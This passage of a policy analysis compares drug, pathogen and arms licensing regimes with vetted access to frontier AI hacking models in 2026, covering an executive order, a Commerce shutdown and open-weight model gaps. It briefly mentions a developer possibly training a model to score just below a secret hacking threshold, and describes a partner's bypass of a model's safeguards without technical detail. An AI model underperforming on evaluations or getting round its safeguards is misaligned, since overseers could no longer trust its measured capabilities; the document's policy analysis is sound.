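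The DEA and NIDA, not Mississippi, decided who could grow marijuana and who could have it, and both were defending a system they ran. NIDA's field was addiction, yet it controlled the supply for studies of marijuana as a treatment. In 1999 HHS moved the scientific review of requests to a wider panel, partly because NIDA lacked expertise in treating diseases. A NIDA official testified that the panel set a very low bar and that every approved project got marijuana, which is hard to reconcile with Bittner's finding about refusals.

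On this record, the agencies' attachment to their own system explains the refusal better than any influence from the university. The court's ruling shows that the refusal was lawful, but not that it was right.

The rules also favoured the incumbent. The law requires the DEA to consider an applicant's experience in making controlled drugs. The DEA explained in the Federal Register's *Controls To Enhance the Cultivation of Marihuana for Research* (2020) that growing marijuana without its registration broke federal law, even where a state allowed it, and that it could count this against an applicant. For decades, therefore, Mississippi was the only applicant that could have recent lawful experience. Existing registrants and other applicants also get 60 days to object to each new application.

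The DEA changed its policy in 2016 and invited more growers to apply. More than 30 did, according to Loyola University Chicago's *DEA Proposes New Rules Aimed to Increase Federal Cannabis Research*. In 2018, lawyers at the Justice Department, which oversees the DEA, concluded that the new policy did not satisfy the treaty. FDA Law Blog's *The Long and Winding Road* called it extraordinary that the DEA had issued a policy its own department then rejected.

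The 2020 rule solved the treaty problem by making the DEA buy the growers' crops and take possession of them. It also weakened the 2004 argument, since the government could control the supply without limiting it to one grower. DEA (2021) announced in May that it had offered agreements to several growers, who would join Mississippi in supplying more than 575 registered researchers. Marijuana Moment's *Federal Marijuana Monopoly Finally Ends As Two Companies Harvest Cannabis* reported the new growers' first crops, 20 years after Craker applied.

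### Agencies with laboratories of their own

The CDC and the USDA both own laboratories that their select-agent programme regulates. GAO concluded in 2017 that the programme was therefore not structurally independent, and that it had not assessed the risks this created. ASIS International's *Containment Strategies* (2018) cites GAO's standard that an overseer should be structurally separate from those it oversees.

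The two agencies had already agreed that each would lead inspections of the other's laboratories. But at least three times in 2015, the USDA branch inspected its own or its department's laboratories, according to Food Safety News' *GAO says USDA needs to tighten up policies at certain labs* (2017). The Express Tribune reported that this happened partly because the agencies had no process to ensure they followed the agreement.

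An earlier GAO review found something closer to unequal treatment. HSToday reported that the programme had referred several incidents for possible enforcement because laboratories failed to kill pathogens completely, but did not refer two such incidents in 2014 at HHS, the CDC's parent department. Capture could produce this pattern of more lenient treatment for the regulator's own side. However, the programme had no consistent written criteria for handling incidents, so disorganisation could also explain the difference, and two cases are too few to tell.

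The agencies accepted GAO's 11 recommendations and carried them all out by late 2020. Under a joint procedure, the two agencies now confirm before and after each inspection that the right one is in charge. The head of the USDA branch reports directly to the office that runs its parent agency. An outside review in 2019 made eight more recommendations, and the programme planned to have an independent board assess the risks regularly.

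These changes stop an agency from inspecting itself, but the USDA still inspects the CDC's laboratories knowing that the CDC will inspect the USDA's. Great Britain avoids this by giving oversight to an independent health and safety agency. Creating a separate agency in the United States would need an act of Congress and specialists who are scarce. The American programme already lacked expertise in 2017, when GAO found that it had asked an expert in physical security to inspect ventilation systems.

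### Developers and their paying customers

An AI company earns money from the people it approves. The DEA collects $296 a year from a heroin researcher, which gives it little financial reason to approve anyone. Suppose a security company employs 50 testers, and each has a model read 20 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process) and write 2 million every working day. At the price OpenAI announced for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, that is $160 a day per tester, or about $1.8 million a year for the company. Discounts for repeated input would reduce the bill, but it would still be far larger than a regulator's fee.

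Revenue gives a developer reasons to approve a doubtful customer, to be slow to expel a large one, or to require an expensive plan. The developer also has reasons to be strict, because a serious attack by an approved member would damage its reputation and could bring new government controls. Developers may refuse too many people, particularly rivals. OpenAI sells its own tools for finding flaws and also decides which security companies may build products on its models.

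Some features of the programmes fit either explanation. Early access often went to major enterprise customers, according to a CNBC report reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Those companies pay the most, but they also run software that millions of people use. Anthropic requires an Enterprise or API plan for Red Team Access, which brings in money and lets it enforce security settings.

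Approval rates alone would not reveal favouritism. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 large customers and 100 small ones apply. Reviewers approve 90% of applicants with complete evidence and 10% of those without it, regardless of size. Large customers have more paperwork, so 90 of them have complete evidence, compared with 40 of the small ones. Reviewers would therefore approve 82 large customers and 42 small ones, even though they applied the same standard to both groups.

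| | Approved with complete evidence | Approved with incomplete evidence | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small customers | 36 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 42 |
| Large customers, same standard | 81 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 82 |
| Large customers, favoured | 81 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 86 |

Large customers are approved at almost twice the rate of small ones under an identical standard. If reviewers then approved half of the large customers with weak evidence, the total would rise only from 82 to 86. The favouritism would be obvious only in the middle column, where reviewers would approve half of the large customers but a tenth of the small ones. Outsiders could see this only if companies published approvals by customer size and strength of evidence together, or let an auditor compare the files.

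### A federal say in who gets new models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave the government a part in choosing who gets the strongest models first. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

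Trusted-partner status provides early access rather than a capability exemption, but Anthropic and OpenAI gave the same organisations both through Project Glasswing and Daybreak.

The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that officials leave off a list cannot sue under it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the classified threshold gives the government some freedom to widen or narrow its review without public notice.

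Officials then had 60 days to design the framework for carrying out the order. They met the 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

People briefed on the framework described parts of it to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the government's review, covered models must stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them.

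The exclusion of open models invites suspicion of industry capture. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and the commerce secretary the week before officials presented the framework to companies. Nvidia staff also attended those presentations, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. These meetings show that Nvidia had access to decision-makers, but not that it changed the decision. Officials could have excluded open models because nobody can restrict a model after people have downloaded it.

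### Who approved the first users of GPT-5.6 Sol?

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners instead of launching it openly as planned. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Press reports gave officials a larger role. An Associated Press story, carried as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), reported that the administration had approved all of the roughly 20 customers. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved them one at a time.

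OpenAI's wording would also fit a company that only sent officials a list of customers. But if officials could remove names, they were approving customers. OpenAI objected to making the arrangement permanent because it "keeps the best tools from users". Delays reduce the company's sales, but they also harm defenders who must wait for the model. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

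Later that month CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the newest models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that the Glasswing and Daybreak partner lists would need government approval through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software flaws. The evidence for this wider change is weaker than for the limits on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI confirmed officials had requested.

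### Is participation voluntary?

A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily. When Trump signed the order, the White House wrote that it was not overseeing all new models because doing so would chill free speech and innovation (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). The order's text supports this position, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also describes the review as voluntary.

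Critics reply that companies cannot safely refuse. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models ten days after the order, and two weeks before OpenAI accepted its limits. We can tell whether a scheme is voluntary by seeing what happens to a company that declines. OpenAI complied, so its case doesn't answer the question. It said it saw compliance as the best route to a wide release, which suggests it expected cooperation to bring the launch forward.

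### Favouritism and secrecy

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction. But Londoño feared that giving the NSA's director so much discretion would let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out" without law, process or oversight.

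The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, imagines officials giving early access to the Republican Party's national committee but not the Democrats', or holding back one company's model while releasing the model of a rival in which the president's family has invested. Nobody has shown that either has happened. Still, both examples illustrate the right kind of evidence, because in each the decision-maker treats two similar applicants differently and benefits from the difference.

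Haste could explain much of what has happened so far. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes the restrictions as "neither Machiavellian nor malicious", and blames company decisions and rushed action by officials. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* acknowledges that an observer could see personal animosity in the June action against Anthropic, but blames the failure on the lack of a trusted, standard process. The only direct comparison available, between Anthropic and OpenAI, is mixed. On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and OpenAI began its own limited release, but Anthropic's Fable 5 remained unavailable.

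Government involvement could also correct for developers' commercial incentive to serve their biggest customers first. The order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Nobody can judge whether officials have done so without the list of partners.

Secrecy makes most sense for the tests. If the NSA published its hacking tests, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn which attacks worry the agency. There is also a case for hiding partners' names, since thieves could use a public list to choose whose accounts to steal. Security may be a reason to delay sharing models abroad, too. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British government testers because it wanted to secure American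 systems first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

None of these arguments requires officials to hide the criteria for becoming a partner. The Munitions List, the select-agent list and the rules for joining either regime are all public. Publishing the criteria would also help applicants. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described trusted-partner status as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

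Craker lost his case, but the DEA had to give him written reasons, a hearing and a decision he could challenge in court. Anyone can therefore compare Bittner's findings with the agency's. The order guarantees none of this to a company that officials leave off a partner list. Officials could keep the list classified and still let GAO or a congressional committee read the applications, the decisions and the reasons. GAO found the select-agent programme's two missing referrals by comparing how officials had handled similar incidents, and an auditor could compare accepted and rejected applicants in the same way.

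## What happens when access is revoked?

Losing an approval usually hurts more than never getting one, because by then staff, stock and half-finished experiments depend on it. But officials who think the holder is dangerous may want to act before the holder can object. The regimes differ in how much warning the holder gets, what reasons officials give, who hears an appeal, what happens to work under way, and how the holder can regain approval.

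### How regulators withdraw an approval

Suppose DEA investigators find that a pharmacologist cannot account for some heroin. The agency ordinarily starts with an order to show cause, which gives the pharmacologist a chance to argue against losing the registration. DEA's *Administrative Actions* lists five grounds for suspending or revoking a registration, including a false application, a drug-related felony conviction, the loss of state authority, and conduct that makes the registration inconsistent with the public interest.

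The order must give the legal basis and summarise the facts, under the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Order to show cause* (2025). The hearing must be at least 30 days after the pharmacologist receives the order (PolicyRisk, *Title 21 Food and Drugs*). The pharmacologist normally keeps the registration until then, and can propose a corrective action plan, such as having a second person witness every dose. If the DEA finds the plan good enough, it can drop or postpone the case.

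The pharmacologist has to respond, though. Under the DEA's *Default Provisions for Hearing Proceedings*, the agency has been able since 2022 to hold people in default if they don't request a hearing in time. According to FDA Law Blog's *What To Do When You Receive a DEA Order to Show Cause* (2025), someone who gives up the hearing can still send a written statement, but any allegation they have not denied counts as admitted. The DEA Administrator then decides the case from the written record.

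The DEA can suspend a registration without the usual warning if it finds an imminent danger to public health or safety. The law defines this as "a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" of death, serious injury or drug abuse, caused by the holder's failure to follow the rules. Foley & Lardner's *Revoking Controlled Substances Registrations* (2019) explains that an immediate suspension lasts until the whole case ends, including any court review, unless the government withdraws it or a court lifts it. A researcher who eventually wins could still lose years of work. The DEA used this power sparingly in the 2010s, and its May 2018 order against the drug distributor Morrison & Dickson was its first in six years.

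Officials in the select-agent programme may suspend a laboratory for not meeting the rules, without showing an emergency, according to FindLaw's *Denial, revocation, or suspension of registration* (2025). The laboratory must then stop using the agents at once, secure them, and follow instructions on what to do with them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative review* (2012) gives the laboratory 30 days to appeal in writing to the HHS Secretary, whose decision is final within the government. A scientist who loses personal access has 180 days to appeal.

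ITAR's harshest administrative penalty is debarment, a ban on taking part in exports covered by the rules. It follows a criminal conviction under the Arms Export Control Act, and the State Department can also impose it for civil violations. Debarment generally lasts three years, and the person must then apply for reinstatement. Large defence companies more often sign a consent agreement, under which they pay a penalty and accept closer oversight but can usually keep exporting. The government buys weapons from many of these companies, so debarring one could also hurt its own armed forces.

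### A laboratory that kept miscounting its vials

The Federal Select Agent Program suspended a laboratory's registration on 11 March 2021 because the laboratory's records did not match the vials in its freezers. The laboratory had reported discrepancies in January 2019, in the autumn of 2020 and in January 2021, and each time its Responsible Official had stated in writing that staff had been retrained. The campaign group Judicial Watch obtained the suspension letter, *Suspension of Registration* (2021), through a freedom of information request, with the laboratory's name blacked out.

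The laboratory had to stop all work with select agents immediately, except for counting them. It had a week to confirm that the work had stopped and the agents were secure. To get its registration back, it had to count every vial, rewrite its inventory procedures, improve its quarterly checks, train everyone with access, and involve the Responsible Official more closely. It had until 11 August, five months after the suspension, to finish, and officials could visit to check the work. If it missed the deadline, it could lose the registration altogether and have to destroy its agents or transfer them to another registered laboratory.

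The laboratory could appeal, but all work had to stay stopped during the appeal. Making the repairs was probably a faster way to resume work than contesting the suspension, especially since the laboratory had reported the discrepancies itself. The weakness of punishing a laboratory on the basis of its own reports is that another that learns of the case might hesitate to report a third mistake, although hiding one would put its registration at even greater risk.

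### Fort Detrick, 2019

The Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, where Bruce Ivins had worked, lost its registration after a series of problems. In May 2018 a flood disabled the base's steam sterilisation plant, and the institute switched to treating its laboratory wastewater with chemicals. Inspectors visited in June 2019. Maryland Matters, citing the Frederick News-Post, reported that the new system failed to meet federal standards, staff had not followed procedures, and some workers had missed periodic retraining.

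The suspension began on 18 July, according to Army Times' *The CDC shut down an Army lab* (2019). A CDC spokeswoman confirmed it but gave no details of the violations. Documents ABC7 later obtained showed that inspectors rated some of the violations serious. Several involved monkeys infected with an agent whose name the CDC had redacted.

The institute was then working on antibody treatments for four lethal viruses, part of a project that had won $22 million that April. Mongilio's *Effect of USAMRIID Shutdown on Research at Fort Detrick Unclear* lists a medical college, a university and two companies among the project's other members. None of them had caused the violations, but they depended on a laboratory that could no longer handle select agents.

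According to U.S. Army (2020), the CDC partly lifted the suspension in November 2019, and Army leaders and the CDC then approved each set of studies separately. After another site visit, the CDC fully restored the registration by letter on 27 March 2020, just over eight months after the suspension. The Army said that the public had never been at risk and that no infectious agents had been found outside the containment areas.

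The suspension covered only select agents, and the new coronavirus was not on the list. The institute could therefore start work on COVID-19 while its Ebola research was still restricted.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

In June 2026, the Commerce Department cut off access to Anthropic's two newest models by imposing a new licence requirement, because Anthropic had no existing government licence to revoke. The department acted under its dual-use rules, the Export Administration Regulations, rather than ITAR.

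- Tuesday 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners.
- Friday 12 June: Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Washington time. It now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including its own employees in the United States. It switched both models off for every customer that evening.
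- Tuesday 16 June: Bloomberg published the letter.
- Tuesday 23 June: Legion LegalTech, a company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government.
- Friday 26 June: Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed off.
- Tuesday 30 June: Commerce withdrew the controls on both models.
- Wednesday 1 July: Anthropic restored access.

Rasser recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his researchers' findings about Fable 5's safeguards to the Treasury secretary. The order came by letter after about 24 hours of scrambling. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had presented their evidence only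 verbally.

Sorting users by nationality would have been hard even among vetted members. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program currently accepts a driving licence as proof of identity, and when an organisation applies, only the person submitting the application has to provide proof. A driving licence doesn't establish citizenship, so Anthropic could know who an administrator was without knowing whether that person, or anyone else in the team, counted as foreign.

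The 26 June letter avoided the problem by exempting whole organisations. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, the letter covered the listed organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list at any time.

Four days later, Lutnick lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic made three commitments. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the company agreed to find and fix security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

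Anthropic published its own, more detailed list of commitments. It promised the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also offered to help write a voluntary security standard for the industry.

These commitments resemble a consent agreement, in which a company accepts closer oversight and is allowed to continue operating. But the State Department publishes its consent agreements and the charges behind them. Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) notes that Commerce settled this case through private letters and published no standard for what triggered the controls or what satisfied officials. Another developer therefore can't tell what it would have to fix to avoid the same order.

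### Is using a model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds given in the 12 June letter. One was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets Commerce privately tell a company it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence services will get its exports. This notice, called an "is informed" letter, takes effect without public consultation.

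The main dispute is whether Anthropic exports anything when a person in Canada types a question and gets an answer. Someone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, clearly receives the technology, but Fable 5 customers never get the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that customers therefore receive a service, and that Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

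The government could reply that users can extract some of a model's knowledge. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers to huge numbers of questions, and Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But a skilled programmer can also sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, and export rules still do not treat giving that program to a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export.

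*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers the government a better argument. Export law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could cover an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the legal framework plausible but thought that to ban all foreign access, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop such answers. The letter did not use this argument, since it restricted the models themselves and named no controlled item that their answers would help to make.

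The order's scope is also hard to reconcile with its second ground. The military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order required the same licence for all foreign nationals, including British engineers in London.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, told the court that losing Fable 5 was making its business less viable. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company claimed a contractual right to use the model. The company also argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and, according to The Next Web (2026), asked the judge to cancel the order.

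The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case, so no judge decided whether Legion was right. Commerce can therefore use the same theory again. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

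Short-lived restrictions often escape court rulings in this way. In a dispute between the weapons maker U.S. Ordnance and the State Department, the D.C. Circuit (2007) found that the Department's later decisions had left nothing to resolve, so it dismissed the appeal and vacated the lower court's ruling. Losing access for 18 days can seriously harm a company, but a federal lawsuit usually takes much longer than that.

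### Was the shutdown justified?

The government's defenders say it acted as a last resort. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. If the bypass did give strangers the hacking skills of Mythos, waiting 30 days for a hearing would have been dangerous. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, accepted that the order might reflect a legitimate cybersecurity concern, though it could also have been disproportionate.

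Anthropic disputes the seriousness of the bypass. It tested weaker models, including its own Haiku 4.5, on the software flaws in Amazon's report. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the one working attack that Fable 5 had produced. If Anthropic's tests were fair, this is strong evidence that the report did not reveal a new danger. The government has published nothing to contradict the tests, but they don't rule out that a more determined attacker could have taken the technique further.

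Even if the danger was real, restricting access by nationality was a poor way to address it. The order did not require Anthropic to exclude Americans, though an American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign spy. It did bar foreign researchers at Anthropic, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards. Anthropic eventually blocked the reported technique by training a new filter. Officials could have demanded that fix while leaving the model available in a more restricted form.

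The shutdown also took the models away from defenders. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* cites a security researcher who reviewed the findings and called the response "an own goal". Customers who had built Fable 5 into their products had to replace it without warning. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to check contracts and data rules before switching to another model. By contrast, when officials narrowed the Canadian arms exemption in 1999, exporters had 30 days to apply for licences or stop.

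Some critics suspected that the export order was revenge. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March after the company tried to limit military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But Hegseth did not issue it, and Commerce already had Amazon's report. In August a federal judge ruled that the blacklisting was unlawful retaliation and that the Pentagon had denied Anthropic the process it was owed beforehand, according to MLex's *Trump administration actions against Anthropic 'illegal and baseless,' US judge rules* (2026). In September a divided appeals court sided with the Pentagon on its security grounds for excluding Claude, as Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reported. Neither ruling covered the Commerce letters.

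The strongest criticism is that nobody outside the talks can check the government's evidence, and that companies that expect a shutdown may share less about their models' weaknesses. This holds whichever side is right about the bypass. Amazon's report was the kind of disclosure officials want. Just Security urged Commerce to publish guidance on the threat, the steps needed to remove it, and whether other models might face the same treatment.

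### When a developer cuts off one user

Anthropic objected that the June order was not transparent or fair, but its own exemption programme guarantees members less protection than a DEA registrant gets. Anthropic can withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion when it sees a breach of its policies, and the programme's rules don't require it to offer a warning, a written explanation or an appeal.

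Suppose the six-person testing firm loses its Red Team Access halfway through a job for a client because a reviewer mistakes an authorised attack for a real one. The firm can still use Claude with the ordinary safeguards, which block much of its work. The rules on reapplying cover refused applicants but don't mention members who have been removed. If Anthropic treated the firm like a new applicant, the firm would wait a week to reapply and then about three more weeks for the two approvals that client work requires, even if Anthropic met every target. By then the client might have hired someone else.

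A developer has good reasons to revoke access before giving notice. If an attack is under way, a 30-day notice would give the attacker 30 days to finish it. Explaining which request raised the alarm could teach a real attacker how to avoid detection. A private company can also choose its customers, and a firm that loses access can try a competitor, whereas a scientist who loses a DEA registration cannot legally get heroin elsewhere.

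Those reasons support suspending access quickly, but they don't explain why there is no later review. Officials stopped the miscounting laboratory's work immediately, then told it what was wrong and what it had to do to resume. Anthropic already does this for one minor breach. A company that exceeds its user limit regains access by removing the extra people. When a developer suspects misuse, it usually has the stored requests, so it could show the member at least some of the evidence.

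| | Notice | Reasons | Appeal | Work under way | Route back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEA, order to show cause | At least 30 days before a hearing | Facts and law in writing | Agency hearing, then court | Normally continues | Corrective plan, settlement or a win at the hearing |
| DEA, immediate suspension | None | Must show imminent danger | Hearing afterwards; a court can lift the order | Stops | Government withdraws the order, or the holder wins |
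| Laboratory with miscounted vials, 2021 | None, though it had reported earlier errors | Breaches listed in writing | Written, within 30 days | Stops, except counting | Five repairs within five months |
| Fort Detrick, 2019 | Inspection the month before | Listed in inspection documents, redacted for the public | Written, within 30 days | Select-agent work stops; other work continues | Partial return after about four months, full return after eight |
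| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | About a day of talks at most | No specific details in the letter | Private talks; a customer sued | Both models stop worldwide; older ones continue | Private commitments; controls lifted after 18 days |
| Anthropic, one programme member | None promised | None promised | None in the rules | Exempted work stops; ordinary use can continue | None set out for removed members |

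Anthropic got its models back sooner than Fort Detrick got its registration back, but a fast return doesn't prove that the process was fair. Anthropic had a large legal team, direct access to cabinet officials and a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. A small testing firm that loses its exemption has none of that bargaining power, so it depends much more on written rules.

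## How does access to an AI model differ, and what designs have been proposed?

A university with a select-agent certificate keeps the bacteria in its own freezer, and a foreign partner under an ITAR licence keeps the drawings. An approved user of an AI model sends requests to the developer's servers and gets answers back, but the model stays on those servers.

### What the developer keeps, and what leaves

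Because of this, a developer can end access almost at once. When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, the company switched them off worldwide the same evening. Officials cannot withdraw a pathogen that way. After its suspension, the laboratory that kept miscounting its vials still had them, and the government relied on the lab's own staff to lock them up. A developer can also log every request, unless it has agreed not to, and tighten a filter for all its members overnight.

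A provider can close a tester's account but can't take back answers the model has already given, such as a working attack program saved on the tester's computer. Cutting off access therefore helps most when misuse takes many sessions. An intruder who relies on the model to choose each step loses that help immediately, but one who needed a single piece of code can keep using it.

A security firm can use a model's answer straight away, but a biologist usually can't. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, points out in *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* that someone planning harm with a pathogen still has to get materials and equipment and make the laboratory work succeed. SecureBio therefore expects dangerous biological ability to emerge gradually in models, with no clear threshold. That makes it harder to decide when a block, and an exemption from it, should begin.

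### Remote applicants and private contracts

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris was able to buy plague bacteria with a false letterhead because nobody visited his address. Nobody visits applicants to the AI programmes either. The company sees documents, an email domain and perhaps a selfie, and it may never speak to the people who will use the exemption.

The companies rely on documents, customers' assurances and monitoring partly because they could not inspect every customer's site. The select-agent programme had 8,902 approved people at the end of 2024. Anthropic allows each organisation with Red Team Access up to 75 users, so 119 organisations using their full allowance would exceed that total. Individuals on any paid plan can also apply for Defense Access.

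AI access programs also rely on contracts. A contract is quick to change, but it binds only the people who accept it. The outsiders who reportedly reached Mythos through a contractor in April had not agreed to any terms. The 2002 select-agent law, by contrast, covers anyone who possesses a listed agent, including someone who stole it. A member who breaks the terms of an AI program mainly risks losing the account. Attacking someone else's computer is a crime regardless of the contract, but lying on an application for an AI exemption does not carry the specific penalties for lying to a federal licensing office.

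A contract with one developer also does not bind its rivals. If another company releases a similar model without a vetting programme, the first company's rules protect much less.

### How long a capability stays rare

The anthrax strain used in the 2001 letters is as dangerous today as it was when it killed a cow in Texas in 1981. A restricted AI capability, by contrast, may become freely available within months, because some developers publish open-weight models that anyone can download. One example is GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used after its break-in.

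*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how far open-weight models trail closed models (those available only through their developers) in hacking. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from work for a data analyst to work for a seasoned expert, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. The network had no defenders. AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

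*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index of general ability instead. For each open model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grows daily until somebody releases a better open model.

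The research group Epoch AI has published similar estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026). Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, also makes a similar estimate in *The state of open source AI* (2026).

| Measured by | Published | Ability | Gap |
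|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Long tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

The estimated gap between open and closed models is longer for hacking than for general ability. Some of the shorter estimates may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model towards questions they have seen, so private tests may measure the gap more accurately. Raschka counted only models that the public could use, which leaves out Mythos.

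Even on the longer estimates, an exemption loses value quickly. If open models trail by four to seven months, the six-person testing firm's three-week wait for its two approvals uses up between a sixth and a tenth of the time before anyone can download something similar. An 11-month wait, the time Canadian researchers needed to get a cannabis licence, would outlast the advantage. A scientist who waits 11 months to study anthrax also loses time, but the approval is worth just as much when it arrives.

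### Why vet anyone if attackers can download a similar model?

The availability of open models is the most serious objection to capability exemptions. If attackers can get what they need elsewhere, the block mainly affects honest people, and the exemption restores access to only some of those who should never have lost it.

In June 2026, Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers could now use models like GLM-5.2 to run long hacking jobs on their own machines, where no developer could see them. Saxe expected criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already sell stolen passwords. The government, meanwhile, had cut defenders off from Mythos. SecureWorld's *Alert*, whose headline said that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs, argued that the Chinese model changed the logic of restricting Mythos.

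GLM-5.2 was probably not that good. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged it the strongest open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. AISI likewise found it level with models released before Mythos.

The objection became harder to dismiss in August, when Z.ai finished GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained it specifically to find security flaws. In the company's tests, the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws and came just behind them at writing attacks. Z.ai withheld the weights for two weeks while it tested its safety controls and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It acknowledged that it could not control how people used or altered the model after release.

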